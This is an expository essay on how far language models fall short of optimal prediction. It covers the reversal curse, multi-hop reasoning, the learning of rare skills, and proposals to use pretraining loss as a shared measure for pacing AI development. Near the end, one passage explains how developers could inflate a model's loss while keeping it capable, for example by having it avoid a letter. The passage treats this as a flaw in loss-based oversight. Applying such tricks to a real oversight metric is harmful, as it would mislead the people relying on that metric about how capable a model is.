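*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) found that a model's accuracy can depend heavily on how common the answer is in ordinary text, even when a task has only one correct answer. In one task, GPT-4 had to decode a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so that "star" becomes "fgne". It decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. A model that could calculate the answer reliably would do equally well on both.

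A predictor that makes mistakes in its calculations has good reason to behave like this. Suppose a model has narrowed the last word of a message to a common word and a rare one. The rest of the message gives them probabilities of 99% and 1%, and the model's calculation picks out the correct word 90% of the time. If the calculation points to the rare word, the odds for it are

(0.01 × 0.9) : (0.99 × 0.1) = 1 : 11,

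so its probability is only 8%. The model does best to choose the common word whatever the calculation shows. It will then be right 99% of the time on such messages, compared with 90% if it always trusts the calculation. But on a test with equal numbers of common and rare answers, it will get every common one right and every rare one wrong.

Now suppose that writing out the steps makes the calculation 99.9% reliable. When the calculation gives the rare word, that word's probability is 91%, so the model should choose it. Developers train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers reached after writing out the steps, so these models should depend less on how common an answer is. Some dependence should remain as long as the calculation can fail.

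The cipher result doesn't prove that GPT-4 was weighing evidence in this way. It may have had less training in producing rare sequences, which would also lower its score on them. *Embers of Autoregression* attributes such effects to the prediction task, the training text and the network's design together. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to measure how reliable the model's calculation is before the model combines it with prior probabilities.

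### Yardsticks for a limited predictor

Since no feasible predictor can save more than a few of the 1,000 pseudorandom bits, an optimum of 128 bits may seem an unfair standard. One alternative is to compare a model only with predictors that face a similar limit. Researchers define usable information for a chosen set of allowed predictors as

usable information in X about Y = lowest expected loss on Y without X − lowest expected loss on Y with X,

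where both terms refer to the best predictor in the set. If the set contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information.

The mutual information between a passphrase and its hash is 100 bits in both directions. For feasible predictors that can compute the hash, the passphrase contains 256 usable bits about the hash, because their loss is 256 bits without the passphrase and zero with it. The hash contains almost no usable information about the passphrase. Usable information therefore depends on direction, and calculation can increase it. Once someone has found the passphrase that matches a hash, writing it down gives other predictors information they couldn't have extracted themselves.

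*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) separates what a limited predictor can learn from what will always look random to it. Among all programs that run within a time limit, take the one with the smallest sum of

length of the program in bits + expected log loss on the data.

The program's length is the data's epiplexity, and its expected loss is the time-bounded entropy. For example, the data might be 1,000 strings from the pseudorandom generator, each with a new seed. Under a feasible time limit, the best program gives every bit a probability of ½, so the epiplexity is close to zero and the time-bounded entropy is about 1 million bits. Without a time limit, the best program contains the generator and has an expected loss of only 128,000 bits. If the generator's code is 5,000 bits long, the epiplexity is roughly 5,000 bits.

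The paper proposes epiplexity mainly as a guide to choosing training data, and reports that estimates of it track how well models do on later tasks. For judging a model, time-bounded entropy is the more relevant quantity. It allows us to split the gap:

gap to the optimum = cost of limited computation + gap to the best limited predictor.

For the single pseudorandom string, the first part is about 872 bits, and the second is close to zero for a model that assigns probability ½ to every bit. The second part is the fairer measure of how well a model has been trained, because it excludes improvements that no training could achieve within the compute limit.

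The gap also depends on how much computation we allow. Opus 4.5's 45% on competition problems might be close to the best that one pass through a network of its size allows, but the same weights reach 90.6% when the model can write out its reasoning. A standard based on one pass could therefore make a model look nearly optimal on problems where it could do twice as well. Nobody can search through every program that fits within a realistic time limit, any more than they can run the ideal corpus predictor, so comparison with a better model again gives only a lower bound on the gap.

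## Facts that models have read but fail to combine

Language models miss some optimal predictions that take very little computation. Suppose a training document states that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film, and a later text refers to the film's director and stops just before the name. A predictor that made full use of the document would predict Barrington's name. A language model that was trained on the document many times may give her name no more probability than an unrelated person's.

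The Bayes-optimal forecast p(x|c, D) depends on both the corpus D and the current text c, but a transformer handles the two differently from each other. The whole prompt is available when the model makes its prediction, so attention can compare any of its words as the question requires. A training document is no longer available by then. It has only changed the weights slightly, in whatever way improved the prediction of its own tokens, and that change may not help with a question that asks about the same fact in a different way.

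### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested this with invented celebrities. They fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained the finished model further) on a small dataset. The name always came first in one group of 30 facts, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description came first in another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A further group appeared in both orders, so the training data included examples of such statements being reversed.

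After training, the largest GPT-3 model answered new questions about the facts it had seen in only one order. For comparison, the researchers gave a GPT-3 model without this training one fact at a time in its prompt and asked about each fact in reverse.

| Order of the fact | Same order | Reversed | Reversed, with the fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

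Accuracy can hide partial learning, so Berglund and colleagues also compared probabilities. They gave the fine-tuned models a description and measured the log loss on the correct name and on a random one. In one run of the largest model, the loss averaged 10.47 nats for the correct name and 10.28 for the random one. None of the 12 runs, across four model sizes, showed a significant difference, though the correct name was slightly less likely in 11 of them.

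This is far from optimal. A predictor that gave each of 30 names equal probability would have a loss of ln 30 = 3.4 nats. If an optimal predictor gave the correct name a probability of 0.9 and split the rest equally among the other 29, the correct name would be 261 times as likely as each of the others, a difference of 5.6 nats in log probability.

Reading "A is B" should raise a model's probability for "B is A", because people often state a fact in both orders. This holds even though models predict what people write, which may differ from what follows logically. The name-first facts never appeared in reverse in the training data, so an optimal predictor should assign a low probability to the description coming first. But once the prompt contains the description, the predictor should still favour the right name, since only one goes with it.

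More training data didn't help. After training on 40,000 documents, the smallest GPT-3 model answered 99.9% of questions correctly when the description came first in both the training documents and the question, but none when the question reversed that order.

The evidence from real celebrities is harder to interpret. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked for the child instead, it succeeded on 33% of these pairs, even with ten attempts at each. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurs in GPT-4's training data, and its later training may have made it reluctant to discuss private individuals. But the Llama-1 base models, which had no such later training, were also much better at naming the parent.

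### What one training step changes

The formula for the loss explains most of this. Let s(b|a) be the score a model gives to token b when the context contains the name a. After the text "a is b", the loss on b is −ln p(b|a), and its derivatives are

p(b|a) − 1 for the score of b, and p(k|a) for the score of any other token k.

A training step therefore raises the score of b after a and lowers the scores of other tokens after a. The reversed question depends on s(a|b), which is not in these terms. If a model stored each ordered pair's score in a separate table entry, training on "a is b" would leave s(a|b) unchanged.

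A sentence of the form "A is B", where A is a name and B is a description, trains a model to predict the description from the name. A real network computes all its scores from shared weights, so the same update could also help it predict the name from the description, but the loss doesn't reward this. Berglund and colleagues call the update "myopic" because it may add information about B to the network's representation of A without adding information about A to its representation of B. The sentence also trains the model to predict the name, but only from the words before it, which don't include the description.

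If this explanation is right, a model should learn the reverse direction once training makes it predict A from B. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. "Valentina Tereshkova flew in 1963" would become "1963 in flew Valentina Tereshkova". These models did far better on reversed questions than models trained normally with the same amount of computation, even though the reversed copies added no new facts.

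*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) studies models that learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, including names that come before their descriptions. These models show the reversal curse less. But *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) reports that even then the network seems to store the two directions separately. If so, the model has learned two associations without learning that one implies the other.

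*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuned models reverse a fact somewhat more often than chance when it belongs to a larger body of connected facts. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have read that eagles have wings, which gives it another way to infer that eagles are birds. Invented celebrities with one fact each provide no such additional evidence, so the failure to reverse facts is most extreme for them.

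Well-known facts appear in both orders in a large corpus, which hides the reversal curse. Golovneva and colleagues argue that it persists even with trillions of training tokens because most facts are rare. Researchers were still proposing remedies in 2026, including one in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. Ordinary left-to-right training still produces this failure, but developers can reduce it by changing the data or the training objective.

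### Two facts from separate documents

A model can also know two facts and fail to combine them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", which together answer the question of where Russ's spouse was born. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on the two facts in separate documents, with 30 wordings of each fact. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the combined question and its answer, so the models saw examples of combining facts. They tested the models on the other 243 pairs.

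The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the combined questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. For the two open models, where loss could also be measured, the loss on the correct city was about the same as the loss on a city taken from another question. A predictor that combined the facts would have had almost no loss on the correct city.

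These networks have more than enough layers for two lookups in a row, but the facts could be stored in the wrong order. If Hay's birthplace is stored in an early layer and Russ's marriage in a later one, the network retrieves Hay's name too late to look up the birthplace. But if facts were stored in random layers, about half the chains would be in the right order, so this can't explain a score at chance. The researchers also forced the right order by training only the early layers on marriages and only the later ones on birthplaces, which didn't help.

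The models sometimes succeeded when both facts were in the prompt, among ten other chains. They also sometimes succeeded when both facts were in the same training document, though in that case they may have learned to go from Russ to Showing in one step.

Llama 3 8B could sometimes combine an invented fact it had learned with a real one it already knew. For example, it learned that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, and then had to name the creator of that person's favourite language. It recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, but answered only about 20% of the combined questions. If it had always combined the facts it could recall, it would have answered roughly 65%. It couldn't have memorised the answers it got right, because the people didn't exist.

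Balesni and colleagues suggest that the network fails to connect the two facts because its internal representations of "Hay" may not match. Training on the marriage teaches it to produce the name as an output, while training on the birthplace teaches it to respond to the name as an input. Writing the name down solves this, since the output then becomes an input. This mismatch doesn't explain why a real second fact works better than an invented one. Perhaps the network sees a language like Scala in so many roles during pretraining (the original training on a large corpus) that it can recognise its own intermediate result, but nobody has shown this.

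Models can fail to combine two facts even when both are in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) gave base models the birth years of three people. For three more people, the prompt gave no year and only named someone from the first group who shared their birth year. The models then had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Every model retrieved directly stated years with at least 99% accuracy. On the question that required combining facts, where guessing scores 33.3%, every model stayed within 5 percentage points of chance except the 8-billion-parameter transformers, which reached about 50%. Most of that advantage disappeared after 500 tokens of unrelated text. These models were each trained on a trillion tokens, so the ability to combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step seems to emerge late. Allen-Zhu recommends adding examples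 of such reasoning early in pretraining.

Larger models do much better. In January 2026, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested models on combining facts they could already recall, with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Without writing out any steps, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of questions that combined two facts and 34% of those that combined three. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%. Three facts require two joins, so if each join succeeded independently 60% of the time, Gemini would answer 36% of the three-fact questions correctly, which is close to its actual score. This suggests that Gemini has some chance of error at each join, rather than being unable to combine facts. Newer models solve harder problems without written steps, so they would probably score higher.

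A model may answer a multi-step question about real facts without combining them, because it saw the question's subject and answer together in training. For example, a model could guess that the United States hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, because plenty of text mentions the country alongside her name. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, who give this example in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, exclude questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

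### A city known only by its distances

Models often fail to combine two facts, but surprisingly, they can sometimes combine thousands. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on documents about five hidden cities, with 5,045 documents for each. Each document gave the distance or direction between a hidden city, which had a made-up label such as "City 50337", and a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. The researchers added noise to the distances, and no document said which city a label stood for.

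When asked directly, without written reasoning, the models named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time. On questions about what people eat there, they gave the right dish an average probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

Another task trained models on flips of biased coins. Telling a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, and each document contained only a little of that evidence. Models trained on the 0.8 coin gave that bias consistently more probability than models trained on the 0.7 coin. From this difference alone, the researchers could tell which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models had been trained on. But the models' own answers were often wrong, because training had shifted the probabilities too little to make the correct bias the most likely answer.

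A third task used hidden variables, each equal to 0 or 1. The training documents showed only whether the sum of a few of them was odd or even. Suppose X1 + X2 is odd, X2 + X3 is even and X1 + X2 + X3 is odd. Comparing the first sum with the last shows that X3 is 0, so X2 is 0 and X1 is 1. An optimal predictor would be certain of the values after a few such formulas. The GPT-3.5 models gave the correct values an average probability of 80%.

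The difference from the reversal curse probably comes from what the loss rewards. Thousands of documents require the model to predict distances from City 50337, and it can already predict distances from Paris well. Making the label's representation more like that of Paris therefore improves all those predictions at once. The model can then use what it learned about Paris in pretraining, much as Llama did with Scala. By contrast, learning to produce Daphne Barrington's name from her film doesn't make any document about her easier to predict.

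The models also had difficulty combining two newly learned items. After learning simple functions from examples of inputs and outputs, they could often write a function's definition and even run it backwards, a skill that could have come from pretraining. But when they had to apply one learned function to the result of another, they beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points. Treutlein and colleagues describe the whole ability as unreliable, even though their datasets contained little except the relevant evidence. In an ordinary corpus, that evidence would be scattered among millions of unrelated documents.

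### Learning which sources to trust

An optimal predictor gives more weight to new claims from a source that has usually been right than to those from one that has usually been wrong, as a reader would. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested whether ordinary training produces this behaviour in Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters.

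The training data included six questions about each of 4,000 famous people, with their names replaced by random strings. Definitions in separate documents paired each string with a person, and each definition began with one of two random tags. In the first stage of training, definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers to the questions, and those with the other tag never did. In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new strings without any questions or answers about them, so the tag was the only clue to whether a definition was true.

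Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new strings better when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The result held over 20 runs with different random strings, and the researchers describe the difference as small but significant. The difference grew with model size and became noticeable at about a billion parameters.

A Bayes-optimal model would treat nearly every new definition with the reliable tag as true, and almost none with the unreliable tag. Each tag appeared with about 1,000 people in the first stage, so Laplace's rule gives the next definition a 1,001/1,002 (99.9%) chance of being true if it has the reliable tag and a 0.1% chance if it has the unreliable one.

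Two other results suggest that the model does not fully infer which sources are reliable. When it was asked directly whom a string stood for, definitions with a completely new tag worked better than those with the reliable tag, which should not happen if the model judges sources by their record. On these questions, the effect also appeared only when the famous name came last in the definition, which is consistent with the reversal curse.

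Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose a simpler mechanism. The first stage may move the weights to a point where an update on a reliable definition also happens to improve the answers to related questions. They measured the directions of the updates and found that updates on definitions and on related questions agreed more when the definitions had the reliable tag. With very large batches the effect disappeared, as the theory predicts, but overall accuracy also fell, so this result is weaker support.

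### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen and colleagues compared the two routes by fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset and, separately, putting the same documents in the model's prompt, or an eighth of them when the dataset was large. On Berglund and colleagues' celebrity dataset, the model with the documents in its prompt was nearly perfect at reversals, while the fine-tuned model's accuracy was close to zero. The fine-tuned model always chose names that had followed a description in training, regardless of the question, as the gradient argument predicts.

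Their other datasets used nonsense words, so that the model couldn't rely on anything it had read before. In one, the model was given the facts that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, and had to conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning on the facts gave results somewhat above chance, and putting them in the prompt worked much better. A larger dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles. Using the prompt had a moderate advantage there, which almost vanished for categories about which the articles gave only one fact.

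Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model, from 2024, and other studies show that putting information in the prompt doesn't always work better than fine-tuning. In *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuning worked better on every task, and GPT-3.5 learned almost nothing about the hidden cities from its prompt. That comparison was uneven, because the prompt held at most 200 examples while fine-tuning used thousands, and the models did not write out their reasoning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that most models also learn the grammar of an artificial language better from fine-tuning, when the test sentences follow the same grammar as the examples.

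These results make sense if models learn regularities that many documents share well in training, but learn little about what follows from a fact that a few documents state. Having such a fact in the context helps. For the question about Russ's spouse, written reasoning can put it there, because the model can recall the marriage, write down "Hay" and continue from that. Written reasoning helps less with a reversed fact, because a model that can't recall the son from his mother's name has nothing to write down, unless it goes through celebrities one by one and recalls each one's mother.

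### Training on a model's own inferences

Models draw these conclusions well when the facts are in the prompt, so developers can have them write out the conclusions before fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues prompted a language model to rephrase and reverse each training sentence. They also gave it the whole training set along with one document and asked for everything that followed from combining them. They then fine-tuned Gemini on the original documents and these inferences.

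This raised accuracy on the celebrity reversals from near zero to about the level of a model with the documents in its prompt. It also improved results on the nonsense datasets, where the fine-tuned model did better than the prompted one in many cases.

An optimal predictor would have gained nothing. Let D be everything the model had trained on, including the new documents, and D′ the text of the inferences. The facts were invented, so the model that wrote D′ could know about them only from D. Apart from chance in the sampling, D′ is then a product of D and computation, and

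p(x|c, D, D′) = p(x|c, D).

Reading D′ doesn't change the optimal forecast, because that forecast already accounts for everything that follows from D. Any improvement in the real model therefore narrows its gap to the optimum.

Extra training on the same facts probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the accuracy of Berglund and colleagues' models stayed at zero no matter how many paraphrases they read in the original order. The improvement was measured in accuracy, so we can't state it in nats from this result.

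Getting all of that gain from a real corpus would also be hard. Lampinen and colleagues' training sets were small enough to mostly fit into one prompt, but a corpus of a billion documents has about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, nearly all of them unrelated, and some conclusions need three documents or more. A developer would have to guess which documents to combine before asking a model what follows from them.

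## What average loss reveals about particular skills

A model can predict text very well on average and still lack a useful skill, because the average counts every token equally and many skills affect very few tokens. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a million, and mastering it cuts the loss there by 2.5 nats. That is a big improvement on that token, enough to raise the probability of the right answer from 8% to 97%. But the average loss falls by only

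2.5 / 1,000,000 = 0.0000025 nats.

A model would have to learn 400 such skills to lower its average loss by 0.001 nats, the smallest difference that three decimal places can show. Reducing the loss by 0.01 nats on a word that appears once in every thousand tokens lowers the average four times as much as learning one of these skills.

If a skill is needed once per million tokens on average, and its uses are scattered at random, a test set of a million tokens has a 37% chance of not containing it. Yet someone who uses the model mainly for that skill will depend on it for almost every answer.

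Training reduces the same average, so it does little to teach a network rare skills. Common patterns change the shared weights far more often, and a network that can't learn everything lowers its loss most by learning those patterns first. The Bayes-optimal predictor doesn't have these limits. Suppose its prior favours short programs, and a program with the skill is 100,000 bits longer than one without it. Each use of the skill saves 2.5 nats, or 3.6 bits, so the longer program's posterior probability catches up after about 28,000 uses. At one use per million tokens, that takes about 28 billion tokens. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens contains 10 million uses, so by the end of it the optimal predictor would be practically certain to use the skill, while a real network might still lack it.

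### Skills in order of frequency

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) assume that models learn separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a network either has a skill or lacks it. In their theory of training, networks first learn the skills that lower the loss most. If every skill lowers the loss by the same amount each time it is used, networks learn the most frequently used skills first.

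The theory also assumes that the k-th most common skill matters for a share of tokens proportional to k^(−1−α), for some positive number α. A network with the n most common skills then has an excess loss from the missing ones of

excess loss ∝ Σ over k > n of k^(−1−α) ≈ n^(−α)/α.

With α = 0.1, doubling the number of skills cuts the excess loss by about 7%, whether from 1,000 to 2,000 or from 1 million to 2 million. The average loss therefore falls smoothly even if the network acquires each skill suddenly, and the curve doesn't show when a particular skill appears.

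Rare skills can still matter a lot together. If α is 0.1 and every token depends on exactly one skill, a skill needed for one token in a million is about the 33,000th most common, and the skills rarer than that account for a third of the tokens. A modest fall in loss late in training could therefore come from very many new skills, each too rare to noticeably change the average.

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on small networks that had to solve many puzzles, some of which came up much more often than others. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether the sum of a particular few bits was odd or even. The networks learned individual puzzles abruptly, usually the more common ones first, while the average loss fell smoothly. The evidence from language models was less clear. As models grew, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly, but on others it declined gradually, perhaps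 because those tokens depend on several skills.

Later work supports the theory on artificial tasks. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws in the multitask sparse parity problem*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) calculated how skills should emerge in a simplified model. With one fitted number, their curves matched those of a two-layer network learning the same kind of puzzle. But *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) found that when hard skills build on easier ones, training on a broad mix of tasks can greatly speed up learning of the hard ones. So when a network learns a skill can depend on which other skills it has already learned.

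Frequency alone can't explain every failure either. Dalal and colleagues' transformers never learned to exploit rotations when the symbols had new names in every sequence, even though half of the sequences used a rotation.

Some evidence suggests that a language model's loss indicates which tokens it has learned to predict. In the OPT family, which ranges from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, models of different sizes had made most of their progress on similar tokens when they reached the same perplexity. Because this result covers only one family, it doesn't show that two companies' models with the same loss would have the same skills.

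### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI published loss figures for 13 base models, all tested on code from its own codebase that it had held out of training. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 at the point where he places the first groundbreaking mathematics by AI. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives 0.732 for the latest model in the record, which OpenAI hasn't released. From GPT-3.5 to that model, the typical probability of the correct next token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 48%.

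Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, of the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the record, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years. The ratio between the two rates is uncertain because only a few models came after February 2026. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR has since put the ratio at about four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted.

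Part of the contrast may come from unusually slow progress before 2026. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart, yet Don't Worry About the Vase notes that their losses barely differ. The pseudonymous commentator gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. Larger training runs could also have added to the jump. If this account is right, the jump reflects a delay at one company more than a lasting change in the speed of research.

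Anthropic's figures partly fit this explanation. In the data that 机器之心 reports, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year, and then to 0.225 by November. The decline sped up, but less than OpenAI's did. The two companies use different test data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

None of these figures shows how far the models still are from the optimum, because nobody knows the entropy of the source. The latest model would have removed 89% of GPT-3.5's excess loss if the entropy of OpenAI's code were 0.70 nats per token, but only 37% if it were 0.30. Extrapolating the curve wouldn't settle the matter, because the constant in a scaling law depends heavily on the formula fitted.

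We can't reliably derive even a lower limit on the older models' gaps from the record. GPT-4's loss was 0.18 nats per token higher than the latest model's, perhaps partly because it was trained on less code or older code, which would have put an ideal predictor trained on the same corpus at the same disadvantage.

### The case for a shared measure

Pachocki wants developers to use loss to compare their progress and to agree on limits they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. As 机器之心 summarises the argument, loss covers a broad range of abilities in one number and saturates more slowly than ordinary benchmarks. It might also give early warning of abilities nobody has tested for, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

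Evidence from the past few years gives this proposal some support. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that loss has remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and that models with lower loss have also done better at reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Raschka emphasises that log-perplexity measures prediction rather than success at tasks, but finds it striking how well it tracks how capable models seem in practice. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

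However, a fall in loss is an unspecific warning, because it shows that a model has improved on some tokens but not which ones. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI could mark 0.76 as the loss at which the first groundbreaking mathematics appeared only after it had happened, and the same record does not show which ability will arrive at 0.70.

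### Tokenizers and test data

A change of tokenizer can distort comparisons between models from the same company. GPT-4o's tokenizer has a larger vocabulary than GPT-4's, so it will usually split the same text into fewer tokens. If it produced 5% fewer tokens on OpenAI's test code, a model with GPT-4's total loss would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. An uncorrected comparison could therefore hide some progress between the two models. The tokenizer change couldn't easily explain the break in 2026, because GPT-4o came out in 2024. Developers can avoid the problem by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens.

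The choice of test data is harder to correct for. Recent models train with more emphasis on code, so they may improve faster on a code test than on other text. For this kind of reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, decided they couldn't use loss on a fixed dataset to compare models trained on different corpora. Instead, they combined training methods and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, and scored the resulting small models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the training compute needed by a factor of 12, while better models and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the same holds at larger scale, changes in training data account for much of the progress that a loss curve is meant to track, but they also make the curve hard to interpret.

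A broader test set doesn't fully solve this, because its average depends on how much of each kind of text it contains. Suppose a model's loss falls by 0.10 nats on code and rises by 0.02 on legal writing. Its average loss falls by 0.04 on a test with equal amounts of both, but rises by 0.008 on one that is nine-tenths legal writing. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures models' fit to 546 separate domains of text. Separate figures make it easier to see where a model has improved, although a domain such as "Python code" still includes many skills, most of them rare.

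OpenAI's test set is also small, as the company acknowledges. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested the curve's shape could be an artefact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase considers this possible but unlikely. If the test data came from only a few projects, one model might do well because it had learned that kind of project, and the average would be a poor measure of how well it predicts code in general.

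Developers could also raise a model's loss without making it less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. If one token in a thousand contained that letter and the model lost 100 nats on each, its average loss would rise by 0.1. A model with a loss of 0.76 would then have a loss of 0.86, close to the 0.876 of the much older GPT-4.5. Kaplan lists subtler methods, such as changing how the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) declines at the end of pretraining. A high loss would therefore be poor evidence that a model is weak, especially if its developer had a reason to keep the loss high.

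### Different capabilities at the same loss

Training after the prediction stage can improve a model greatly while its base model's loss stays the same. Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI created to combine results from many benchmarks into one measure. 机器之心 gives these figures:

| Model | Loss of base model | Capability index |
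|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The first three models have nearly the same loss but differ by up to 22 points on the index. Much of that difference comes from reinforcement learning, which trained o1 and o3 to reason in writing before they answer. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower limit on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. That lower limit can only apply to overall capability, since a model with low loss may still lack any particular rare skill.

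Capability indexes show no break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. In December, METR's researchers proposed a hypothesis to explain this, which Techkoll summarises. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example for written reasoning, and using them better can improve benchmark scores with little change in loss. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from better reasoning in some years and from better prediction in others, so that the indexes rose steadily throughout. The loss record alone isn't enough to test this hypothesis.

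Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated in November 2026 how much models improve when loss stays constant. The sample consisted of 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each one's base model on text written after all the models' training data, correcting for tokenizers, and fitted

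index score = a + b × loss of base model + c × release date.

The coefficient c, the expected improvement between models whose base models predict text equally well, was 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so models at fixed loss improved 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text, code or a mixture of other sources, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's test set contains only code.

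The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in index scores, so loss and release date together predict these models' capability well. Loss alone would miss a substantial trend over time. If two models were built on equally good base models but released 18 months apart, the formula would predict a score about 10 points higher for the newer one.

The 52% is the share of progress associated with everything that changed over time apart from loss, because the regression uses release date to stand in for all of it. Besides training after pretraining, that could also include better use of written reasoning, and base models that learned more useful things at the same average loss. The estimate starts with models that already reason in writing, so it leaves out the effect of switching to reasoning. GPT-4o and o3 came out less than a year apart, but they differ by 22 points at the same loss, far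 more than 6.9 points a year would predict. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, particularly if a limit on loss led developers to put all their effort into later training.

### Predicting benchmark scores from loss

Within a family of similar models, loss predicts total benchmark scores fairly well. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) studied 36 models from 11 designs, whose training compute covered five orders of magnitude. It estimated each model's loss from the model's size and amount of training data, then fitted an S-shaped curve relating loss to benchmark scores. When fitted to weaker models, the curve predicted the total scores of models with ten times as much effective compute with an average error of 6 percentage points.

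Scores on single tasks were harder to predict than totals. More than half of the tasks had errors below 10%, but some had far larger ones. Totals are easier to predict partly because errors on different tasks cancel. If predictions for 100 tasks were each typically wrong by 15 points, and the errors were independent, the average would typically be wrong by only 1.5 points. The actual error for totals was larger than that, which suggests that errors on many tasks went in the same direction, with scores rising earlier than expected on many tasks at once, or later on many at once.

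The method also needs some progress to extrapolate from. If every model so far scores close to zero on a task, many S-shaped curves fit the data equally well but can give different predictions of when the score will rise. This is usually the case for a rare skill that no model has learned yet.

Multiple-choice tasks were among the hardest to predict. One reason may be that the loss on the correct answer doesn't determine whether the model chooses it. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 10% and the most probable wrong answer 12%. A better model gives the correct answer 13%, which lowers its loss on that token by 0.26 nats. The better model gets the question right if the wrong answer stays at 12%, but if the wrong answer rises to 14%, at the expense of tokens that aren't among the options, it gets the question wrong despite the same improvement in loss.

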